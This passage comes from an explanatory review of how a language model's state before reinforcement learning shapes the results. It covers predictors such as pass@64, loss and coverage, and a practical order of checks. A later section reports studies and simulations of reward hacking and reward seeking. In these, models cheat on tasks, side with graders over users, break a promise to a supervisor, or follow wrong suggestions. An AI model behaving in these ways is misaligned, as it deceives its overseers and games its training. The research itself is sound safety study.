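|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task or its format | It has seen too few examples of the task | A better prompt, or a short phase of SFT on examples written by a similar model |
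| Solves smaller versions of the same problem | It hasn't learned to carry the method far enough | A range of easier versions in the training set |
| Gets part of the way, in different ways | A 0/1 reward treats all these answers alike | Partial credit from tests or a reference solution, then a 0/1 reward |
| Succeeds when given a short opening | It rarely finds the right approach alone | Training on the problem both with and without the opening |
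| Fails even when given a long opening | It may lack the necessary knowledge | Further training on material that contains the knowledge |

The last row is the least certain. Qu and colleagues expect that hints won't be enough for such problems and suggest that a model may have to train directly on solutions. However, SFT on human solutions made the models worse in both experiments that tried it on hard mathematics.

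## Can the result of RL be predicted before training?

A developer often has several candidate starting models but can run full RL on only one. Measurements taken before training are good for ranking candidates that share a base model and similar training data. They are less reliable for comparing models from different families, and least reliable on problems the model has never solved.

### Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning

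Practitioners usually choose the candidate with the highest accuracy after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in many different ways, then trained them with GRPO. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL.

The model with the highest score after SFT often didn't have the highest score after RL. Repeating the same SFT examples raised the Mistral model's accuracy before RL for up to four passes, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest worked solutions raised accuracy before RL faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but led to a lower score after RL. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but gains less from them.

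Repeating examples can also help, however. For the same amount of SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. The number of passes alone is therefore not enough to identify the best candidate.

Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors. One was held-out loss, the average SFT loss on worked solutions kept out of training. It starts to rise when a model overfits its training examples, even while benchmark accuracy is still improving. The other was pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per problem. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy after RL, where 1 means the candidates rank in the same order on both.

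| What differed between candidates | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT data and number of passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of SFT data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

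Held-out loss can't compare candidates trained on different selections of examples, because each does better on held-out solutions that resemble its own training set.

Each correlation comes from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, so the small differences between held-out loss and pass@64 mean little. Predicting a model's final score is harder than predicting how the models will rank. When Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the Mistral models in the second row and used it to predict the scores of the other half, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation in final scores on average, pass@64 57% and pass@1 29%.

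The correlations also leave out the third model, Qwen3-4B-Base. SFT raised its accuracy substantially, but after RL most versions scored about the same as the model without SFT, or lower. Pass@1 failed to predict RL results for this model, and the paper doesn't report whether pass@64 would have done better.

Pass@64 has an advantage over pass@1, which can't distinguish a model that reliably solves a few problems from one that occasionally solves many. Suppose one model always solves 10% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but pass@64 is 10% for the first and 99.9% for the second. Only the second model produces groups containing both correct and incorrect answers, which RL can learn from.

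### Average loss and coverage

An average loss can hide a similar difference. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Coverage Principle* using coverage, the probability a model gives to good answers. Two models can be compared on a set of problems with one correct answer each, where the loss on a problem is −ln p and p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
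|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.1 on every problem | Almost 1 on 90% of problems, one in ten billion on the rest |
| Average loss | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 90% |
| pass@100 | 99.997% | 90% |

Model B is much better for a user who wants one answer, but Model A is the better candidate for RL because it will solve each problem some of the time. Model B has almost nothing left to learn on 90% of the problems and will almost never earn a reward on the others.

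Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile that separates the two models:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Here y is an answer drawn from the data, π(y|x) is its true probability in the data, and π̂(y|x) is its probability under the model. The profile measures how often a good answer is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so a lower value is better, despite the name. At N = 100, the value is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B. The loss is the average logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π̂(y|x), plus a constant that depends only on the data, while the profile shows how often this ratio is very large.

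A low loss does guarantee some coverage, because Cov_N is at most the KL divergence between the data and the model, divided by ln(N/e). In the example, this limit is 2.3/3.6, or 0.64, which is too loose to tell the models apart. The limit usually gets looser for longer answers because the divergence adds up over tokens.

Chen and colleagues also prove that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage even when the loss is poor. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an unusual kind. A training set of 500 answers then has about a 61% chance of containing none of that kind. A model that fits such a set exactly assigns the unusual kind zero probability, so its expected loss on new data is infinite, even though it covers 99.9% of answers.

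In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well at small N, but coverage predicted it better at large N. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best for repeated sampling.

Nobody can compute the coverage profile of a real language model, because the true probabilities in the data are unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint and each rival, they count the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count against any rival, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. This requires the checkpoints' probabilities for existing text but no new samples.

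The theory proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. It doesn't prove the same for RL, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimum requirements for RL are unclear.

### Could better exploration replace coverage?

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that an RL method that searches more cleverly can work with less coverage without anyone having to score more answers, but the model still has to sample more of them.

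Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best reachable model and its probability under the starting model. It is roughly the number of samples needed to get a high-reward answer by chance. If the best model gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

Methods that seek out informative answers can learn from few scores even when this coefficient is huge. But in the worst case, the number of samples any method must draw grows with the coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer. A method can keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears, or it can search for parameter settings that make the answer likely. When the model has many parameters, searching through their settings takes even longer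 than sampling.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It samples many answers from the starting model but gets scores only for pairs of answers that differ in a way earlier pairs did not. This would save money where scoring is expensive, as with human judges, but would save little where a program checks answers almost for free.

The results hold for a simplified model in which training adjusts weights on a fixed set of features. The worst case also has only one prompt, so the model can't train on easier ones first. Real models sometimes can, as with the graph puzzles in the previous section, so a low success rate on a hard problem doesn't by itself predict failure.

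### Pretraining loss in chess

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, whose analysis of individual moves appears in an earlier section, also tested whether pretraining predicts the result of RL. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with 20 million to 680 million parameters. Every model went through the same SFT recipe first. The results fit this law:

pass@1 after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20).

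L is the pretraining loss on held-out human games, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute in floating-point operations. The curve f gives the expected score at 10²⁰ operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. For example, if f were 40% and g were 5 percentage points, the law would predict a score of 35% at 10¹⁹ operations.

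Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and this relationship grew stronger as RL continued. The rank correlation was 0.93 in absolute value at 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Pretraining loss predicted scores better after a lot of RL than just after SFT. The rate of gain also rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, while model size had a weaker effect.

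When Shen and colleagues left out each run in turn, the law predicted it well from the others. But they fitted the law only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the stronger models were already near the maximum score, so the models' measured rate of gain was too low. The straight line in log₁₀ C must eventually fail at every difficulty, because scores can't exceed 100%. The law also covers only pass@1, and pass@16 depended more on pretraining than on RL.

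As a check outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and applied the same SFT and RL to each. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This is weaker evidence than the chess results because all 14 checkpoints came from one run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

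### Why loss works in chess but not everywhere

Shen and colleagues found that loss predicted the result of RL almost perfectly, while Chen and colleagues found that it can be misleading. The two groups compared different models and used loss to predict different outcomes.

The chess models all learned from one collection of games, in a single pass, and differed greatly in size and amount of training. Under those conditions, a model with a lower loss probably also has better coverage, as the theory of next-token training would lead us to expect. In the graph task, Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from training in which the loss kept falling after coverage began to worsen. They also predicted success over many samples, where rare answers matter most, whereas the chess law predicts success on a single sample.

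This explanation hasn't been tested directly, because Shen and colleagues didn't measure coverage. It is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that held-out loss ranks models fine-tuned on the same dataset but not on different ones. Loss is useful for comparing candidates mainly when they share their data and training method.

### Complete solutions and component skills

A low pass@k doesn't show why a model fails. Qu proposes two measurements for each kind of problem. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is how reliably it carries out each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. The second score is that of the least reliable step, since a single missing skill can block the whole solution.

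If the model scores high on both whole problems and individual steps, RL should mainly make it produce the solutions it can already find more often. If it can do the steps but never completes a solution, it needs help combining them. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs further training before RL. A model that solves whole problems but fails the tests of individual steps may be using another method, or the tests may be poor.

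Qu tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 41738 into 17384, then 47384. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right.

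Qu used SFT to teach different versions of each model either F alone or both operations, then trained some versions on 100 or 300 examples of mixed chains. Qu measured success on 150 new problems with 64 samples each, before and after 150 GRPO updates. The table shows pass@1, with pass@64 in brackets. Results after RL are averages over three runs.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
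|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) |
| F, then 100 chains | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17.2% (3.3% → 37.6%) | 0.1% → 23.4% (2.0% → 24.2%) | 0.5% → 39.9% (9.3% → 55.1%) |
| F and G | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) | 0% → 47.6% (0% → 50.0%) | 0% → 0% (0% → 0%) |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4% → 45.2% (18.0% → 48.2%) | 54.8% → 97.9% (63.3% → 99.1%) | 4.6% → 31.1% (7.3% → 32.2%) |
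| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1% → 98.8% (89.3% → 100%) | 96.0% → 98.9% (98.7% → 99.8%) | 19.2% → 86.8% (53.3% → 97.1%) |

In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly in isolation, but neither Qwen model gained anything from RL.

Gemma did learn, even though it had solved none of the test problems before training. Qu found in the training logs that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL some successes to learn from. If it solved each of those six once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 test attempts would fail about 64% of the time. Qu doesn't report the same count for the Qwen models, so they may also have had a few solvable prompts and been less lucky.

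Otherwise, success on complete solutions predicted the results well. Nine versions solved at least one test problem before RL. Ranking them by pass@64 before RL gives the same order as ranking them by pass@1 after RL, except for one reversed pair. Ranking them by pass@1 before RL reverses two pairs. The versions differ so much that either measure can rank them, so this experiment doesn't show the advantage of pass@64 that Kang and colleagues found.

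The component test predicted the result of RL less well. Models trained on F and 300 chains still scored 0% or 1% on G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some chains and gained from RL. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that testing components improves the forecast. Testing them may still help in choosing a remedy, because the same 100 chains had no effect on models that knew only F but made RL work in models that knew both operations.

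### Supplying the first steps

Qu also describes a test, called the handoff curve, for finding where a solution breaks down. The tester gives the model the first step of a correct solution, then the first two steps, and so on, and measures how often the model finishes correctly from each point.

Suppose a model never solves a four-step problem alone, but succeeds 2% of the time when given the first step and 60% when given the first two. The second step is probably the obstacle. If success stays near zero until only the last step remains, the model may have trouble with the later operations or with keeping track of them. A hint that names the next operation without carrying it out can then show whether the model fails to choose the step or fails to perform it.

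Some increase is inevitable because a longer opening leaves less work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a four-step solution 66% of the time alone and 90% when given the first three steps. A tester should therefore look for a rise larger than expected from the model's success rates on single steps. Qu proposes the test but gives no results from it. The test is also harder to apply to mathematics problems, because they often have several valid solutions and an opening from one may not suit the model's usual approach.

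### Differences between model families

Accuracy before RL is an especially poor predictor of accuracy after RL when models come from different families. In *Distributional Clarity*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DAPO and averaged their accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 42.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started nearly as high at 18.8%, reached only 21.3%. OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mid-training on reasoning, started lowest at 14.3% and reached 27.8%.

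Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to distributional clarity, which is how well a model's own probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They give each answer a score equal to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. For each answer, a is the average distance between its score and the scores of other answers in the same class, right or wrong, and b is the average distance to the scores in the opposite class. The answer's silhouette value is

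s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the average over all answers to a problem is S, which lies between −1 and 1. If two right answers score 0.90 and 0.92 and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.72, S is 0.90. If the right answers score 0.90 and 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.92 and 0.72, S is −0.45.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen's right and wrong answers formed fairly separate groups, while those of the other two models overlapped. Success rates were also much higher on problems with a positive S than on those with a negative S (52.3% against 6.5% for Qwen, and 40.8% against 3.1% for OctoThinker). Sun and colleagues argue that separate, compact groups make RL updates steadier, because the answers that training should make more likely already differ clearly from those it should make less likely.

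These comparisons don't show that clarity predicts the result of RL, because they come from models that had already been through RL, which may have produced the separation. Sun and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.815 between S and pass@1 during training, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. According to the paper, Qwen started training with a higher S than the other two models, but OctoThinker and Llama both started very low, and OctoThinker gained over five times as much as Llama. Llama also trained on a different problem set, so the three runs were not a controlled comparison.

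The measure has two further weaknesses as a predictor. S is undefined when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so it gives no information about problems the model never solves. It would also be just as high if the wrong answers were more probable than the right ones.

The best evidence that clarity is a useful measure comes from using it during training. When Sun and colleagues gave more weight to problems with low clarity, after correcting for direction, OctoThinker's average rose from 27.8% to 30.1%. It reached 28.7% when they instead gave more weight to problems with low success rates, and 27.5% with random weights. Clarity therefore seems to contain some information that the success rate doesn't, although the gains for Qwen and Llama were only about one point.

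### A practical order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need no sampling and to save RL runs for last. All sampling should use the same prompt, temperature and token limit as the planned RL run. The table gives rough sizes for each check.

| Check | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, for candidates trained on the same dataset | No sampling | Drop candidates with both a higher loss and a lower accuracy than another |
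| 8 answers to each of 1,000 training problems | 8,000 answers per candidate | Estimate the share of mixed groups, and find faulty graders or answers cut off by the token limit |
| 256 answers to each of 200 problems | 51,200 answers per candidate | Rank the remaining candidates by pass@64 |
| 32 answers from each of four openings, on 50 unsolved problems | 6,400 answers, plus correct solutions | Decide whether to add hints, easier problems or further training |
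| RL on three of the candidates | Up to about 2,900 GPU-hours in Kang and colleagues' setup | Fit a line that predicts final scores for the rest |

The second check should use training problems because they supply the rewards, as the Gemma result shows. If rewards have more than two levels, the standard deviation of the rewards on each problem is more informative than the share of mixed groups. If 8,000 attempts produce no correct answers, that is a reason to sample more or prepare the model further, since RL could still succeed.

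The pass@64 check needs the most sampling, but 51,200 answers is about 1% of the number in DeepSeek's R1 run. The last check takes far more compute, and stopping the RL runs early to save compute is risky because the candidate that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. Three runs may also be too few to predict scores accurately. When Kang and colleagues fitted a line to three models that differed in their amount of SFT, pass@64 explained on average 80% of the variation among the remaining Llama models, but only 52% among the Mistral ones.

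## Does the same dependence shape reward seeking and other behaviour?

RL can change behaviour that the reward doesn't directly score, such as how readily a model accepts a wrong suggestion or why it does a task well. The starting model also matters for these changes, because training strengthens whatever habits appear alongside rewarded answers. Small simulations show clearly how this works, but there is less evidence from real models because few experiments have varied how common a trait was before RL.

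### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a model can finish a coding task by method A or method B, and both earn a reward of 1. Every other answer fails and earns 0. Before RL, 60% of the successful answers use A and 40% use B.

The split between methods A and B stays at 60/40 if the model never fails, because all advantages are then zero, but it widens if the model sometimes fails. Each update raises a method's score in the network in proportion to its advantage times its probability. The two methods have the same advantage, but A is more probable, so its score rises more. The log ratio ln(a/b) grows at the rate (a − b)(1 − R), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B and R is the average reward.

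How far the split moves depends on how much the model has left to learn. The results in the table come from following the exact gradient in very small steps until 99% of answers succeed.

| Success rate before RL | A's share of successes before RL | A's share after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% (no signal) |

These figures follow because the odds of success stay proportional to t³/(1 − t²)² throughout training, where t is A's share of the successes minus B's. An incidental preference for one method therefore becomes nearly universal on tasks the model rarely solved at first. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio between the two methods unchanged, so the gap widens because of the path training takes.

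Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models just before RL, proves for this kind of toy model that the likelier of two equally rewarded answers always becomes more likely relative to the other. In its simulations, runs that start from an exact tie and sample a few answers at a time drift towards one answer or the other, whereas the exact gradient would preserve the tie. Early successes are few, so chance matters. If a group contains a single success, there is a 40% chance that it used method B, and a large step towards B can reverse A's lead. Later updates then enlarge B's lead instead. Over 1,000 successes, B's share would usually fall between 37% and 43%, so large batches and small steps make the outcome more predictable.

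Geodesic also simulates a choice between solving tasks properly, which works 80% of the time, and cheating, which always works. When nearly every attempt fails, the average reward is close to zero, and the proper approach gains faster if it is more than 1.25 times as common as cheating. Once the model mostly uses the proper approach, the average reward rises to about 0.8. Cheating still earns 0.2 more than that, so it slowly spreads. With exact gradients, the model always ends up cheating, and a start that favours the proper approach only delays this. With sampled gradients, some runs from such a start learn to cheat early.

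The same arithmetic applies to motives. If a wish to help the user and a wish for high reward lead to identical answers in training, the reward can't separate them, and the one that starts out more common should come to dominate. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who used SFT to build starting models with a known mixture of two such tendencies and saw similar dynamics under RL. They set the starting mixture themselves, whereas Geodesic assumed it in its simulations.

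All these models give each method or motive its own adjustable score. But in a language model, two methods share weights and often most of their steps, so reinforcing one can also strengthen the other.

### When does an untargeted trait spread?

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for how a trait's average level changes in one update:

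change in trait level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If 10% of answers show the trait and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as probable on average, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1, or 0.05, and the share of answers showing the trait rises to 15%. If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero. The formula is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population.

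The formula is true by definition for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer. Its close match to the changes Soubki and colleagues measured therefore confirms that their sampling was good enough, but doesn't confirm a theory of why traits spread. They say the formula accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them.

Their experiment on hints is more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, where the prompt included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct final answers. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there was no suggestion, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than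 a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. The experiment shows that a trait's link to reward matters. The researchers measured the tendency to follow suggestions before and throughout training, but every run began from the same model, so the experiment does not show how much a trait's starting level matters.

They also tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activity during RL on grade-school problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of the change happened within about five steps, although accuracy continued to improve. The researchers considered only features that were active in at least 10% of answers, so these results give little evidence about rare traits.

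### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A reward-hacking model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, with or without such reasoning. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

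Reward-seeking reasoning may be rare in a starting model, but it has an unusual property, which is that it could help in every training environment. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this in a toy model. Each answer either includes reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, and the model has a separate skill level for each case. Three things then happen during training:

1. Whichever kind of reasoning earns more reward in an environment becomes more common there.
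2. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.
3. Some of the change in one environment carries over to others.

If reward-seeking reasoning starts out more successful than the model's ordinary skills, it has to become common before those skills catch up and remove its advantage. When training uses more environments, more of them reinforce this reasoning at the same time.

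In the simulations, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That means the number of environments needed, N, follows a power law in the starting probability p:

N ≈ c · p^(−k),

where c and k are positive constants that depend on the other assumptions. However rare the reasoning is at first, enough variety can make it dominant.

A simplified calculation shows how such a law could arise. While p is small, the gradient that strengthens the reasoning is proportional to p, so the reasoning takes time proportional to 1/p to become common. If gains in the reasoning carry over between environments and gains in ordinary skills don't, training on N environments cuts that time by a factor of about N, while the ordinary skills take as long as before to catch up. The number of environments needed is then proportional to 1/p, so k = 1, and reasoning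 that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

The starting probability and the early advantage of reward-seeking reasoning in *Physics of RL* are assumptions, not measurements from any language model. The post also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking model do it, which it calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader commented that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour any widely useful habit, including many that developers want.

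Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises such arguments in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test explanations. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address them.

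The researchers report verifying the framework in several RL pipelines, which supports using it to measure training pressures. Whether greater variety would produce reward seeking in a particular model depends on how common such reasoning is at the start of training and how well it transfers between tasks.

### Reward seeking during one RL run

The best evidence from a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. A model that acts to please its grader will usually behave the same way as one that acts as its developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and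 company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

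In a separate test on 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers generally grew during RL, while choices between two authorities that were not graders changed much less. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better.

Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, rather than the probability of reward-seeking reasoning used in the toy models. The study's comparison begins with an early RL checkpoint, not the model before RL. It shows that reward seeking grew during the run, but not how rare it was at the start or whether a lower starting rate would have prevented the growth. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking reasoning, two checkpoints from the same lineage explicitly discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts, so such reasoning was not rare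 by then.

The increase may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the increase. The two models differ in both pretraining and RL, so the failed replication can't show which of these matters.

### Beneficial traits and accidental personas

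RL can also spread behaviour that developers want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented an ordinary RL mixture at OpenAI with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute but without the added training. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other fields.

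The reward targeted the traits directly, so only their improvement in other settings was untargeted. The comparison covers two trained models and doesn't vary how often the starting model showed each trait. It's reasonable to assume that the traits were already fairly common, since RL had examples to reinforce, but this is inferred from the result.

A replication suggests that the starting model matters. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones with other models. They hypothesise that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models and that those models had less room to improve. The second explanation would match what happens with problems that a model always solves.

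Randomness can matter as much as the starting model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, asking it to choose its own reward after each answer. The runs produced different personalities, from a party loyalist to one that expressed love for the universe. Each step used only four prompts, so chance could have a large effect. The model giving the rewards was also changing, which added a second source of drift.

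In Zhong's checks before training, the model always said that it was Qwen3.5 and always denied having feelings. After training, some versions gave other identities and many claimed feelings, although many also answered yes to almost any question. Traits that never appeared in the initial samples can therefore become common. This is consistent with the covariance formula, because a language model gives every answer some probability and each update can make new answers likely enough to be sampled before the next. The absence of an unwanted trait from the starting model's samples is thus weak evidence that RL won't produce it.

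### Reading a failed ability test

Evaluators can use RL to find the limit of a model's abilities by training it on a task and measuring how much it improves. Improvement shows that the model can learn the task, but evaluators learn much less if the model never earns a reward, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

Suppose a run makes 5,000 attempts at a task with a 0/1 reward and none succeeds. The table shows how well this rules out different success rates, assuming the rate stays constant during the run. The last column is the factor by which the result should raise the odds that the model can't do the task at all, rather than succeeding at the stated rate.

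| Success rate | Chance of no success in 5,000 attempts | Change in the odds of "can't do it" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | × 149 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | × 1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | × 1.05 |

The failed run is strong evidence against a success rate of one in a thousand, but almost no evidence against one in a hundred thousand. A rare success could still matter for some dangerous abilities. If the rate is one in a hundred thousand, the lowest in the table, someone who can check answers easily and make 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

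Two experiments from earlier sections show how such a failure can mislead. An evaluator who saw only the copy that Clay and colleagues trained against the correct AIME answer would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the problem. An evaluator with a small budget would have stopped Sun and colleagues' factory-puzzle run before its performance suddenly rose.

A report of a failed test should therefore give the number of attempts, the number of successes and the share of mixed groups. The result is more convincing if the model also fails when given partial credit, easier versions of the task and the opening of a correct solution. Evaluators can also check the test by running it on a model known to succeed on rare attempts. If RL doesn't improve that model either, the procedure is too weak to support a conclusion about the first model.

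SFT on worked examples can also get past the lack of reward, but a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned the skill from the examples. Its success doesn't show that it had the ability before, though the result is still useful if other people could obtain similar examples.
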